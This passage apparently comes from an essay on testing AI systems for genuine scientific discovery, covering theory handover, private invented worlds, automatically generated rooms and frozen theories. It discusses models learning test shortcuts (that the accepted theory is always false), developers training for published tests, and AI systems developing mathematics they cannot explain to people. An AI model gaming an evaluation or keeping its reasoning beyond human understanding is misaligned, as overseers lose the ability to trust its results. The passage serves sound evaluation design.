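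A theory that people can't understand is harder to test. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can share with one another but not explain to humans, and suggest that people might still recognise a discovery by how much it compresses the data. The handover is another check, because the fresh solver can be an AI system. If the theory helped other AI systems but not people, it would be a framework for machines, and people could test its predictions but not use its ideas.

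A system could also predict very well without having a framework to hand over. Shalyt and colleagues point out that such a system can't have a crisis in Kuhn's sense, since its developers would retrain it when it went wrong. It would get no credit for invention on the graded-help test, which seems right even if the system is extremely useful.

### Any published test becomes a training target

Once developers know how a test works, they can train for it. Wiemann and colleagues keep 11 of their 22 worlds private so that models can't memorise those answers. But a model trained on similar worlds could still learn that the accepted theory is always false, or that the answer is usually a hidden object. Testers could detect the first habit by including worlds in which the accepted theory is true. To detect the second, they could have several teams design worlds independently, and use each world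 only once.

Automatic generation can supply new worlds with little effort, but someone has to check how hard they are. Yang and colleagues used AI to turn two rooms into three new ones. GPT-6 Astra sometimes discovered the laws of the original rooms but never those of the new ones. The new rooms were meant to be harder, so this difference doesn't show that Astra had learned anything specific to the originals.

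Training for the test would be harmless, or even welcome, if it made systems better at real discovery. Wiemann and colleagues expect that training could raise scores on their worlds, but warn that the improvement might not extend to other science. The frozen theories can show whether it does, because developers can't train on experimental results that don't exist yet. If a new model needs much less help in invented worlds but its frozen theories are no better than before, its developers have probably trained it to pass the test.
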